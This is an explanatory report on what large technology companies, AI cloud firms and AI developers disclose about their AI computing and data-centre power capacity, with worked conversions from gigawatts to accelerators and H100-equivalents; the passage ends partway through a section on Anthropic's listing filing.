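# What large technology companies disclose about their AI computing and power capacity

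## How AI capacity is measured

AI computing capacity is the amount of specialised hardware that companies have for training and running AI models. Nearly all of it is in data centres, which are buildings full of networked computers with their own cooling and power supply. Forecasters of AI progress track it because developers have improved their models largely by using more computation. Epoch AI, a research institute, compiles many of the public figures on AI hardware. Its dashboard *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the computation used for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

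Rough estimates exist of how much AI computing power there is, who owns it and how fast it is growing. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, which expresses any mix of AI chips as a number of Nvidia H100s, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, up from 63% in early 2024. The computing power of the AI chips that manufacturers sell each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months.

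Epoch AI estimates the number of chips from the chip makers' revenue, then divides them among buyers using analysts' estimates, remarks to investors and the buyers' capital spending, which the buyers do not split into AI and everything else. A single remark can strongly affect the result. For the quarter ending in January 2026, Nvidia's comment that its five largest cloud customers made up slightly over half of its data-centre revenue helped constrain the estimate. Most of this inference would be unnecessary if the big buyers published their chip holdings, but they mostly publish figures in dollars, gigawatts and megawatt-hours, which forecasters have to convert into numbers of chips.

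### From money to computation

Measurement starts with capital expenditure, or capex, which is spending on long-lasting assets such as chips, servers, buildings and land. In Epoch AI's cost model, an AI data centre costs $38 billion for each gigawatt that reaches the computers, with $26 billion going to servers and networking and $12 billion to the building, land and utility works. S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026) gives a lower range of $25–30 billion per gigawatt, which excludes custom-designed chips. Different definitions of a gigawatt probably explain part of the gap, since Epoch's figure drops to about $30 billion when the gigawatt also covers cooling and electrical losses. Companies also spend money before the capacity is ready to use. A gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, and Epoch allows roughly three months between the sale of a chip and its first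 use.

Much of the money goes to accelerators, chips built for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. A count of accelerators alone is misleading because a new model may do several times the work of an old one. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the total computing power of those shipments doubled.

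The H100-equivalent corrects for this. It is the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second (additions or multiplications on numbers eight binary digits long), divided by the H100's 1,979 trillion and multiplied by the number of chips. In an example from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit relies on data-sheet maximums, but memory and the links between chips also matter when a model is answering users. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold, so the unit already understates this growth.

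The electricity that chips use can be measured as power or energy, which are easy to confuse. Power is the rate at which a device uses electricity at a given moment, in watts. Energy is the total it uses over a period, in watt-hours. A 1,000-watt microwave oven running for six minutes uses 100 watt-hours, the same as a 10-watt light bulb left on for ten hours, but the microwave needs wiring that can carry a hundred times the power.

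A data centre's power capacity is the most electricity it can draw at one moment, measured in megawatts (millions of watts) or gigawatts (billions). Its energy use is the total electricity it consumes over a year, measured in megawatt-hours or terawatt-hours (trillions of watt-hours). Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) estimates that a single accelerator draws around 1,000 watts at full load. Running at that level all day, it would use 24 kilowatt-hours. An average American household uses about 29 kilowatt-hours a day, according to Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026).

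The chip accounts for less than half of what the site draws on its behalf. For servers built on Nvidia's GB200, Epoch AI works outwards from the chip in steps:

- multiply the chip's power by 1.53 to include the ordinary processors and other parts in the same server;
- multiply by 1.14 for network switches and management machines;
- multiply by 1.4 for cooling, lighting and electrical losses.

Multiplying the factors gives 2.44 watts at the site for each watt at the chip. The first two factors convert chip power to IT load, the part of the site's power that reaches computing equipment. The last is a form of power usage effectiveness (PUE), a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses.

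Companies publish PUE as a yearly average, and Google's was 1.09 in 2025. Sizing a site requires the ratio at full capacity, which is somewhat higher because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest operators and 1.4 for all others.

### Two conversions and a 1 GW example

The number of accelerators a site can run follows from its power:

**accelerators supported = site power ÷ (PUE × IT power per accelerator)**

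IT power per accelerator here includes the chip's share of the server and the network. The energy the site uses in a year is:

**yearly energy = power capacity × load factor × 8,760 hours**

The load factor is the average power drawn divided by the power capacity, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. (Power plants have a counterpart, the capacity factor: average output divided by maximum output.)

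For example, a site with 1 GW of power capacity and a PUE of 1.2 has about 833 MW for computing equipment, because cooling and losses use a sixth of the total. At 1.7 kilowatts (kW) of IT power per accelerator, that is enough for about 490,000 accelerators. At a load factor of 0.8, the site draws 800 MW on average and uses about 7 TWh a year.

The 1.7 kW figure is reasonable for a mixed fleet. It matches the mix of Nvidia's Hopper chips (which include the H100) and newer Blackwell chips that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) attributes to OpenAI at the end of 2025. Values for individual chips range from well below to well above this figure. The table applies the first formula to the same 1 GW site, using Epoch AI's power and performance figures for each chip.

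| Accelerator | IT power each | Number in a 1 GW site | Site's computing power (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.87 kW | 957,000 | 630,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1.45 kW | 574,000 | 574,000 |
| Mixed Nvidia fleet | 1.7 kW | 490,000 | 790,000 |
| Nvidia GB200 (per GPU) | 2.09 kW | 399,000 | 1,010,000 |

The site with the fewest accelerators has the most computing power. Nvidia's GB300 draws even more power per accelerator, about 2.2 kW, so the count falls to roughly 376,000. The Trainium2 row is the least certain because Amazon publishes no official power specification, so Epoch estimated it.

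The other inputs affect the estimate less, but they still matter. Raising the assumed PUE from 1.2 to 1.4 cuts the estimate from 490,000 accelerators to 420,000. If the 1 GW refers to IT load rather than the whole site, the estimate rises to 588,000. Companies often don't specify which they mean. When converting OpenAI's published gigawatts, Epoch AI assigns a 90% probability that they refer to IT load and 10% that they refer to whole sites. Across the 99 data centres that Epoch AI tracks, 15.7 GW of IT power corresponds to 20.4 GW of site power, so confusing the two causes an error of about 30%.

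Power per accelerator depends on how operators run the hardware. They can hold chips below their maximum draw and fit more of them behind the same grid connection. Nvidia projects that its power-management software and careful site planning could together allow up to 40% more capacity of its new Rubin chips.

The energy estimate depends mostly on the load factor, which is average consumption as a share of capacity. Epoch AI puts it at 60–80% because of idle time and maintenance, so the 0.8 in the example is at the top of the range. At 0.6, the same site uses 5.3 TWh. A reported 7 TWh could therefore come from anywhere between 1 GW and 1.33 GW of capacity. New sites may fall below the 60–80% range. The International Energy Agency (IEA) notes in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that operators fill data centres with servers gradually and often ask for a larger grid connection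 than they need at first.

Maximum power demand and average power use are easy to confuse in world totals. Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold through 2025 at full load at once would take about 30 GW. The IEA puts the electricity use of all data centres, AI or not, at 485 TWh in 2025, an average of 55 GW. Dividing 30 by 55 does not give AI's share of the total, because the first figure is a maximum and the second an average. At load factors of 0.6 to 0.8, the chips would use 158 to 210 TWh a year. Actual use in 2025 was lower because many of them arrived during the year or were still waiting for installation.

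### Why a gigawatt supports more computation each year

Each generation of accelerators does more calculations per watt. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) put the gain for leading chips at 40% a year, which doubles efficiency about every two years. Epoch AI still used that rate in November 2026. Nvidia's B200, from 2024, does roughly three times as many calculations per watt as its A100, from 2020. With servers and networking included, the figures behind the table above give 688 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT load for the H100 and about 1,210 for the GB200, a 76% improvement.

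The data centre that Oracle runs for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, has a fifth less IT power than the one Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana (824 MW against 1,037 MW), but Epoch AI estimates that it has a quarter more computing power. The sites use different chips, Nvidia's Blackwell in Abilene and Trainium2 in New Carlisle.

The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months, and the record for electrical power every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Together, these rates imply that computation per watt has grown about 43% a year, close to the 40% for chips. This is weak confirmation, because Epoch often infers a site's computing power from its electrical power and a guess at the chips inside.

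A forecaster who follows gigawatts alone will underestimate growth in computation. OpenAI's power capacity roughly tripled in 2025, while Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the company's computing power more than quadrupled. At any one company, computation per watt rises in jumps as new chip generations ship, rather than by a steady 40% a year, and older chips still in service hold down the average. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its Rubin generation by the quarter that ended in July 2026, according to Epoch AI, so Rubin's effect on computation per watt was still to come.

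According to Epoch AI, computation per watt and computation per dollar have improved at about the same pace, so the power used per dollar of AI chips has stayed roughly flat. Capex can therefore be converted into gigawatts at a steadier rate over time than either can be converted into computation, provided one knows how much of the capex went to AI.

### Who reports, and through which channels

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle are the largest data-centre operators, known as hyperscalers. All except Meta run large businesses renting computing to other companies. Specialised AI cloud firms, often called neoclouds, mainly rent out accelerators, and CoreWeave is the best known. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the computing they use.

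Several companies can include the same accelerator in their figures. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that Microsoft rents some of its capacity from neoclouds and rents it out to its own customers. Adding the gigawatts reported by a neocloud, a hyperscaler and an AI developer could count the same building three times.

Large technology companies' figures reach the public through four main channels. One is securities filings, the annual and quarterly reports that listed companies must submit to regulators, which include capital expenditure, leases and purchase commitments. An independent auditor examines the annual financial statements, and the regulator's staff review filings from time to time, but the auditor's opinion does not cover management's accompanying commentary.

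Most gigawatt figures appear in earnings calls, where executives discuss the quarter with investment analysts. On the calls for the last quarter of 2025, the chief executives of Microsoft and Amazon each reported adding a gigawatt or more of capacity. S&P Global notes that they measured these additions in power rather than in servers or chips. No auditor checks these remarks, although securities law penalises statements that materially mislead investors. A gigawatt figure may refer to operating capacity, which is already connected and available to installed computers, or to contracted capacity, which the company has secured by agreement but may not be able to use for years.

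Environmental reports, usually yearly, cover electricity use, PUE, emissions and purchases of clean power. Companies commonly hire an outside firm to give "limited assurance", a lighter check than an audit, on selected numbers.

The remaining disclosures are announcements in press releases, blog posts and executives' social media posts. These include many of the largest figures, often for sites that have not been built yet, and nobody routinely checks them. Outsiders can sometimes check the figures later against local building and air-quality permits or satellite images.

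## Gigawatt figures from the large cloud companies

The gigawatt figures that executives give on earnings calls are the most current public numbers on how much capacity the large cloud companies are adding. They come out within about a month of the end of a quarter. But no accounting standard defines a gigawatt of data-centre capacity, and executives rarely define it, so listeners have to infer from the wording what stage the capacity has reached and which facilities the total covers.

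### From announcement to use

Data-centre capacity passes through about six stages:

1. The company announces a site or a target, sometimes before it has land or power.
2. It contracts for the capacity by signing a lease, a power supply agreement or a building contract.
3. Builders put up the site.
4. The utility connects it, so that the building could run computers.
5. Technicians fill it with servers.
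6. The servers go into use, for customers or for the company itself.

Contracted capacity begins at stage 2 and operating capacity at stage 4, which comes much later. On Amazon's July 2026 call, chief executive Andy Jassy said the company starts spending on a data centre two years before servers can go in, but buys the servers only a few months before they enter service (transcript in StatementDog's *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*). Chips also wait between delivery and first use, a period Microsoft calls "dock-to-live" time. On its own July call, Microsoft (2026) reported cutting this time by nearly 50% over the year for new GPUs in its largest regions, but did not give the number of days.

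Microsoft's leases show that a company can commit to data centres well before they are built. The Irish Times' *Microsoft signs $130bn in data centre leases* (2026) reports that the company signed more than $130 billion of new data-centre leases in the quarter that ended in June 2026, which raised its lease commitments by more than two-thirds. Microsoft added about a gigawatt of capacity in the same quarter.

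Contracted capacity can also arrive late. Suppliers that had agreed to provide Microsoft with computing missed their delivery dates in the following quarter, and Microsoft moved some of its GPU rental contracts to the first half of 2027, according to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings* summary of the October call.

"Contracted" capacity can also mean capacity a company has sold. In its April 2026 results release, Amazon (2026) announced that OpenAI had committed to use about 2 GW of Trainium capacity and that Anthropic would secure up to 5 GW. These customer commitments do not show that Amazon has the buildings or power to supply that capacity. OpenAI's share only starts to ramp up in 2027.

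### What a total includes

Two accurate totals for the same company can differ because they cover different things. For example, a total can measure site power or IT load, and Microsoft and Amazon executives do not make clear which they mean in the remarks quoted below.

Gigawatt totals also depend on whether they include rented computing. A hyperscaler can own a building, lease one and install its own servers, or rent computing from a specialised AI cloud firm that owns the servers. Jassy said in October 2026 that most of Amazon's capacity is "either owned or long-leased" (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*). Microsoft rents more widely. ServerNews' *Microsoft увеличила срок службы ЦОД до 25 лет*, a Russian report on the company's October call, lists CoreWeave, Nscale, Lambda, Iren and Nebius among its suppliers. Leaving out rented computing therefore understates the capacity Microsoft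 can offer customers more than it does Amazon's.

A figure for added capacity can be gross, counting everything that opened in a period, or net, subtracting what closed. Executives almost always talk about what they have "added", which sounds like a gross figure, but a promise to double total capacity has to be net.

Suppose a company has 10 GW of site power in owned and leased buildings, with a PUE of 1.2, and rents another 1.5 GW. It could report 8.3 GW (IT load only), 10 GW (site power) or 11.5 GW (site power plus rented capacity). If it then opens 2 GW of its own sites and closes 0.5 GW, it could report adding 2 GW (gross) or 1.5 GW (net). All of these figures would be true, but a reader who compared 8.3 GW (IT load only) one year with 13 GW (site power plus rented capacity) the next would calculate growth of 57% instead of about 13–15%.

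All of these totals may include ordinary cloud computing. Microsoft and Amazon usually give capacity for the whole business rather than for AI alone.

### Microsoft's series

Microsoft has disclosed enough figures for a rough series, though the unit changes. In July 2025 Satya Nadella, its chief executive, said the company had "stood up" more than 2 GW of new capacity in the previous 12 months and had more than 400 data centres in 70 regions, according to RCRTech's *Cloud and AI drive strong quarter for Microsoft* (2025). "Stood up" suggests that the capacity was at least connected.

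Three months later, Nadella said Microsoft would increase its AI capacity by more than 80% in the fiscal year to June 2026 and roughly double its total data-centre footprint over two years, according to CRN's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*. He also said that Fairwater, a new AI data centre, would open in 2026 and grow to 2 GW.

Microsoft then added about a gigawatt of capacity in the December 2025 quarter, according to S&P Global. Nadella reported "another gigawatt of capacity" for the March 2026 quarter, according to MarketBeat's *Microsoft Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*. Microsoft used the same phrase for the June quarter, according to its transcript, and reported 31 new data centres, for a total of 88 over the fiscal year.

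Microsoft added about a gigawatt in each of three quarters, or roughly 3 GW, not counting the quarter that ended in September 2025. In the whole previous fiscal year, it added "more than 2 GW". Microsoft was almost certainly building faster, but the rounding makes it hard to say by how much. If "a gigawatt" means anything from 0.8 to 1.3 GW, the three quarters total between 2.4 and 3.9 GW.

The series includes no published result for the target of 80% more AI capacity. The target was for the fiscal year that ended in June 2026, but Nadella's prepared remarks on the July call did not mention it. They covered overall capacity instead, a different measure that gives little information about accelerators.

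The unit changed again in October 2026, when Nadella said Microsoft had added 24 data centres across five continents in the September quarter, compared with 31 in the previous quarter (Martin, 2026, *Microsoft’s profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending*). The accounts of the call by Martin, AlphaSense and ServerNews give no gigawatt figure for the quarter's additions.

The sites vary so much in size that their number gives only a very rough estimate of gigawatts. The 31 data centres and about 1 GW in the June quarter average about 32 MW each, and at that average 24 more would be about 0.8 GW.

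At its planned 2 GW, Fairwater would equal more than 60 sites of average size, so new capacity could have risen or fallen when the count fell from 31 to 24. The number of sites is also growing more slowly than capacity. Adding 88 sites to a base of just over 400 is a rise of about a fifth in a year, while doubling capacity in two years requires growth of 41% a year. Both can be true only if new sites are larger than old ones or existing sites expand.

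The doubling has no firm starting date. In October 2025 it was to happen "over the next two years", in CRN's paraphrase, which points to autumn 2027. In July 2026 Nadella said Microsoft remained on track to double "in just two years". "Remain on track" suggests the same deadline, but the two years could also be counted from July 2026, which would move the deadline to mid-2028.

### Bloomberg's total for Microsoft

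The series gives only additions, not a total. On 10 September 2026, Bloomberg reported a total of about 12 GW, rising to about 38 GW by 2032, citing people familiar with Microsoft's plans. CNA's *Microsoft plans 38 gigawatts of data center capacity by 2032* carried a summary of the report. The total covers owned and leased sites but not capacity rented from specialised AI cloud firms, according to Asianet Newsable's *Microsoft Eyes Massive Data Center Push To Triple Computing Power*, which put the 2032 figure at more than 38 GW. Bloomberg's sources cautioned that the plan could change because of regulation, technology and long building times.

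Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw disputed the report, saying the planning figures were not accurate, but gave no figures beyond those in the latest results, according to *Yavaşlama yok* on the Turkish site DonanımHaber. Shaw may have been objecting to the 2032 plan, the current total or both. ServerNews repeated the 12 GW figure in its account of the October call, but as an estimate, so its account does not independently confirm the figure.

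The 12 GW figure fits Microsoft's own statements. Subtracting the 3 or 4 GW added since October 2025 leaves a base of 8 or 9 GW, and doubling that over two years gives 16–18 GW by autumn 2027. To get there, Microsoft would have to add 4–6 GW in the 13 months after Bloomberg's report, or about 0.9–1.4 GW a quarter, which is close to its recent pace. If the two-year period began in July 2026 instead, the target would be around 24 GW by mid-2028, and Microsoft would have to add more than 1.5 GW a quarter.

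The plan for 2032 is to go from 12 to 38 GW, which means adding 4–5 GW a year, again about what Microsoft adds now. That is growth of 20–24% a year. Doubling every two years from 12 GW would instead give 96 GW after six years. The two-year target describes a short period of fast building, and Bloomberg's figures don't support projecting that pace into the 2030s.

According to CNA's summary, only about 2 GW of the 12 GW was centred on AI-specific chips, and that share was to grow to about a third of the 2032 total. AI-specific capacity would rise about sixfold, from 2 GW to nearly 13 GW, while the rest of the fleet would grow from 10 GW to about 25 GW.

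If Microsoft's AI capacity grew by the targeted 80% to reach 2 GW, it rose by only about 0.9 GW, less than a third of the total capacity the company added over the year. The comparison is loose because Microsoft's target may include rented accelerators, which Bloomberg's total excludes. Still, it suggests that "another gigawatt" of capacity may not all be for AI.

East US 3, one of Microsoft's largest new sites, is near Atlanta and is mainly for ordinary processors from Intel and other makers. It was due to add about 300 MW in 2026 and to exceed 1 GW within a few years, according to 李's *算力短缺倒逼AI基建扩张，微软拟将数据中心容量提高两倍至38GW*, a Chinese account of the Bloomberg report. AI agents also use many ordinary processors, as Microsoft cloud executive Alistair Speirs pointed out in the same account, so some of this capacity will serve AI without accelerators.

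### Amazon's gigawatts

For a time, Amazon was the more open of the two. In its October 2025 results release, it reported adding more than 3.8 GW in the past 12 months. On the call, Jassy said that Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, had doubled its power capacity since 2022, would double it again by 2027, and expected to add at least another gigawatt in the last quarter of 2025. He also came close to defining that capacity, which is rare, saying that it "consists of power, data center and chips", according to CRN's *Amazon CEO Explains Layoffs, Buying ‘A Lot Of Nvidia,’ AI Chip Innovation*. Taken literally, this puts the 3.8 GW at stage 5, meaning that the computers are installed.

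Jassy gave no total, as The Next Platform's *AWS “Bullish” On Homegrown Trainium AI Accelerators* noted, but the statements together imply a minimum. If AWS had doubled its capacity since 2022, it had added as much as it had in 2022. AWS added 3.8 GW in the last 12 months alone, so it had at least 3.8 GW in 2022 and at least 7.6 GW in October 2025. This assumes that "added" is net of closures and that "double" was not rounded up. The true total could be a good deal higher, since the calculation ignores everything AWS added between 2022 and autumn 2024.

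With the gigawatt from the fourth quarter, Amazon would have at least 8.6 GW at the end of 2025. Its plan to double capacity by the end of 2027 would then require adding an average of 4.3 GW a year, or more if it started above 8.6 GW. That is somewhat faster than the 3.8 GW it added in its record year.

By July 2026 Amazon was disclosing only the ratio. On the call, Justin Post, an analyst at Bank of America, said Amazon had been more open than its peers about gigawatts. He asked how many it would add in the second half of the year compared with the first, and what it planned for 2027. Jassy replied that Amazon was on pace to have twice the power capacity by the end of 2027 that it had in 2025, according to StatementDog's transcript. He confirmed the earlier target but gave no gigawatt figure. He also didn't specify which point in 2025 he meant, which matters because AWS's capacity was well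 above its January level by the end of that year.

Jassy's statement in the October 2026 results release (Amazon, 2026) gave revenue growth and a forecast of more than 40% growth in both 2027 and 2028, but no figure comparable to the 3.8 GW in his statement a year earlier. Millward reported that Jassy mentioned capacity deals of hundreds of megawatts and of gigawatts on the call, with visibility into 2029, but these are again contracts rather than added power. Amazon's most recent firm figures for added power therefore date from its 2025 results.

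### An accelerator every 14 seconds

Jassy gave a new figure in October 2026, saying AWS was installing an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds. A year has 31.5 million seconds, so this rate would give about 2.25 million accelerators a year, or 570,000 in the September quarter. Rounding makes little difference, since any interval from 13.5 to 14.5 seconds gives between 2.2 and 2.3 million a year.

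Amazon reported earlier, in an April 2026 release, that it had "landed" more than 2.1 million AI chips in the past 12 months, or one every 15 seconds. More than half were Trainium. This agrees well with the later figure, and the two suggest that the number of chips per year had grown by only about 7%, though computing power may have grown much faster.

Jassy did not specify the period, the chip models, or whether the rate subtracts chips that Amazon removes. "Installing" is a different stage from "landing", which may mean only that the chips had arrived. Of these uncertainties, the chip model matters most. The table calculates totals for 2.25 million accelerators from the power and performance figures that Epoch AI uses, with a PUE of 1.2.

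| Assumed mix | IT load | Site power | Computing power (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Amazon Trainium2 | 2.0 GW | 2.3 GW | 1.5 million |
| Half Trainium2, half Nvidia GB200 | 3.3 GW | 4.0 GW | 3.6 million |
| All Nvidia GB200 | 4.7 GW | 5.6 GW | 5.7 million |

The same remark is compatible with a nearly fourfold range in computing power. If more than half of the chips were still Trainium, as in the year to April, the last row cannot be right and the middle row is a reasonable first guess. It is only a first guess because Amazon has been moving to newer Trainium generations with different power and performance.

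The middle row's 4.0 GW is close to the pace that Amazon's doubling plan requires. The match is weaker evidence than it seems because the plan also covers ordinary servers, while the 14-second figure covers only accelerators.

The next table sets out the main statements from both companies with the stage that each wording suggests.

| Company and date | Period | Figure | Likely stage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
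| Microsoft, July 2025 | Year to mid-2025 | More than 2 GW added | Connected or later | RCRTech |
| Microsoft, October 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | AI capacity up more than 80% | Plan | CRN |
| Microsoft, April 2026 | March quarter | "Another gigawatt of capacity" | Connected or later | MarketBeat |
| Microsoft, July 2026 | June quarter | "Another gigawatt of capacity"; 31 data centres | Connected or later | Microsoft |
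| Microsoft, October 2026 | September quarter | 24 data centres | Connected or later | Martin |
| Amazon, October 2025 | Past 12 months | More than 3.8 GW added | Filled with computers | Amazon |
| Amazon, October 2025 | December quarter | At least 1 GW more | Plan | CRN |
| Amazon, April 2026 | Past 12 months | More than 2.1 million AI chips "landed" | Delivered, perhaps not installed | Amazon |
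| Amazon, July 2026 | 2025 to end of 2027 | Power capacity doubles | Plan | StatementDog |
| Amazon, October 2026 | Not specified | One accelerator about every 14 seconds | Installed | Millward |

### Meta, Oracle and Alphabet

Earlier statements from the other three hyperscalers use different units again. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that Meta would bring roughly a gigawatt of computing online that year and end it with more than 1.3 million GPUs. Few executives give both power and chip figures, but these two can't be used to calculate power per chip, because the gigawatt was one year's addition and the 1.3 million was the whole stock. A year later Zuckerberg announced a plan to build tens of gigawatts within the decade, which belongs at stage 1.

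Oracle told investors in December 2025 that it had handed over close to 400 MW of data-centre capacity to customers in its latest quarter. This is a stricter measure than Microsoft's "added" because it excludes sites that Oracle had connected but not yet handed over.

Some of Alphabet's gigawatt figures come from energy deals. In December 2025 it agreed to buy Intersect, a developer of power and data-centre projects, and said the purchase included several gigawatts of projects in development or under construction. Such a total mixes electricity supply with demand. A gigawatt of solar panels cannot keep a gigawatt of computers running around the clock, because the panels' average output is far below their rated capacity.

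### How much weight the figures can bear

In July 2025 Nadella said Microsoft was scaling its own data-centre capacity faster than any competitor. Three months later Jassy said Amazon had added more power in the past year than any other cloud provider. Both may have been right, if Microsoft grew by a higher percentage and Amazon added more gigawatts, or if the companies differed in what they counted. Neither published enough for an outsider to tell whether the claims were true.

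Reported additions deserve more trust than plans because they describe something that has already happened. Companies attach disclaimers to their targets. Microsoft began its July 2026 call with the standard warning that actual results could differ materially from its forward-looking statements and that it had no duty to update them. It could therefore let the 80% target lapse without explanation.

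Executives also choose when to give a number, so gaps in the series are hard to interpret. Companies had good reason to publicise capacity when customers wanted more than they could supply, because they could expect each new gigawatt to bring in revenue. *Microsoft Q1 FY’26 earnings* (Foley, 2025) reported that in October 2025 Microsoft expected its shortage to last until at least June 2026. A company may stop giving the figure because a quarter was weak, because rivals could use it, or because it has a better number to show.

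The third explanation fits Amazon at least as well as the first. AWS sales grew 39% in the September 2026 quarter, the fastest in nearly five years, which suggests Amazon had not stopped adding capacity. Microsoft's case is less clear. Azure, its cloud computing service, grew 48% in the same quarter, but suppliers were late and the number of new sites fell. A forecaster should treat the missing gigawatt figures as unknown rather than assume either zero or one gigawatt.

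Companies also sometimes start reporting a number. Martin noted that Microsoft now reports Azure's sales every quarter, after years of reporting them only occasionally. It could do the same for power capacity.

Even an exact gigawatt figure leaves large uncertainty about the growth of AI computing power. One gigawatt of site power added in a quarter supports about 1 million H100-equivalents if all of it runs Nvidia GB200s, but only about 240,000 if 30% of it runs accelerators, with the mixed Nvidia fleet from the earlier example. The figures on the calls are good evidence that Microsoft and Amazon have each been adding gigawatts a year, and they are useful for catching estimates that are far too low or too high. They are not enough to determine whether a company's AI computing power doubled in a year or grew by half.

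## Figures from AI developers and specialised AI cloud firms

Guessing what share of a company's capacity runs AI is much less of a problem for companies that do little else, such as CoreWeave, OpenAI and Anthropic. They have no large general cloud business, so nearly all of their gigawatts are for AI.

The match is not exact, because AI data centres also hold ordinary processors. Anthropic's agreement with Amazon for up to 5 GW covers Amazon's ordinary Graviton processors as well as its Trainium accelerators, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX's ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs*. Most of the ordinary processors will presumably support AI work too. These firms also announce far more capacity than they operate, which is a bigger difficulty.

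### CoreWeave's active and contracted power

In its results for the quarter that ended in September 2026, CoreWeave (2026) reported more than 1.7 GW of "active" power, which roughly corresponds to operating capacity, and more than 4.6 GW of total contracted power. If the total includes active power, as the wording suggests, about 2.9 GW was under contract but not yet available.

Earlier figures come from the company's release from the year before (CoreWeave, 2025) and, for June, from *CoreWeave Reports $2.58 Billion Q2 2026 Revenue Amid Infrastructure Expansion* (The Energy Mag, 2026).

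| End of quarter | Active power | Contracted power | Gap | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 0.59 GW | 2.9 GW | 2.3 GW | 20% |
| June 2026 | 1.5 GW | 3.7 GW | 2.2 GW | 41% |
| September 2026 | 1.7 GW | 4.6 GW | 2.9 GW | 37% |

Over the year, active power nearly tripled while contracted power grew by 59%. In the latest quarter, contracted power grew faster, by about a quarter, compared with about 13% for active power. Contracted power is therefore a poor guide to when active power will grow, because it can grow faster or slower than active power in a given period.

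The gap could take from a year and a half to more than three years to close. CoreWeave added nearly 500 MW of active power in the June quarter but just over 200 MW in the September quarter, and it expects to end 2026 with more than 1.85 GW. Its chief executive, Michael Intrator, said almost all of the company's power was online or permitted, according to Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026). A permitted site may still need buildings, a grid connection and servers.

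Estimating CoreWeave's chip count from its active power takes fewer assumptions than it did for Microsoft or Amazon. If the 1.7 GW is IT load, it would support about 1 million accelerators, or 1.6 million H100-equivalents, assuming the mixed Nvidia fleet used earlier at 1.7 kW per accelerator. If it is site power and the peak PUE is 1.4, the estimate falls to about 710,000 accelerators, or 1.15 million H100-equivalents. Both estimates assume that CoreWeave has installed enough servers to use all of its active power.

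For smaller firms, the public figure is often the size of a single deal rather than the capacity they operate. For example, TensorWave will supply OpenAI with 457 MW of AMD-based capacity over six years, according to *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026).

### SpaceX

SpaceX acquired xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in June before the company's stock-market listing, reports about 1.0 GW of "compute power" at its Colossus and Colossus II sites, with more power capacity available for data-centre operations. The wording suggests that the 1.0 GW covers only computing equipment, not everything the sites can draw, but the filing's glossary doesn't define compute power, although it defines gigawatt and PUE.

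On its August earnings call, SpaceX (2026) reported 1.4 GW of "nameplate compute" at the end of June, up from 1 GW in March and 0.4 GW a year earlier. A power plant's nameplate capacity is its rated maximum output, so the phrase probably means the most power the installed computers can draw. According to Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% in Q3*, the figure was 1.7 GW by the end of September, up from 0.6 GW a year before. That is almost the same growth as CoreWeave's.

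SpaceX's plans are harder to compare because its figures measure different things. Elon Musk, its chief executive, said in his prepared remarks in August that computing capacity at the end of 2027 might be closer to 10 GW than to 5 GW. Later on the same call he gave a "tentative target" of 20 GW of power and cooling by then, with close to 15 GW likely after delays, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk says SpaceX data centers will crush competitors* (2026). Both statements can be true, since power and cooling have to be in place before the chips, but the 20 GW figure may include capacity for chips that SpaceX has not yet installed.

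By October SpaceX expected about 3 GW of data-centre capacity at the end of 2026 and another 10 GW in 2027, according to Hargreaves Lansdown's *SpaceX (Q3 Results)* (2026). If the 3 GW is measured the same way as the 1.7 GW, the company would have to add 1.3 GW in one quarter, after adding 0.3 GW in the previous quarter.

SpaceX's total also does not measure the capacity xAI has for Grok. SpaceX earns its AI revenue mainly by renting capacity to the AI developers Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI, according to Khaleej Times' *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026).

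### Anthropic

Anthropic published unusual detail about its computing contracts when it registered for a stock-market listing in October 2026. It disclosed partners, dollar amounts, dates and exit rights, but not capacity in gigawatts or a breakdown by chip type, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

The dollar total depends on the version of the filing and on what one includes:

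- A confidential draft listed at least $518 billion over a decade with six partners, about 80% of it non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*.
- The first public version had the total blacked out, as International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) noted. Tom's Hardware added up the named deals and got $782–807 billion.
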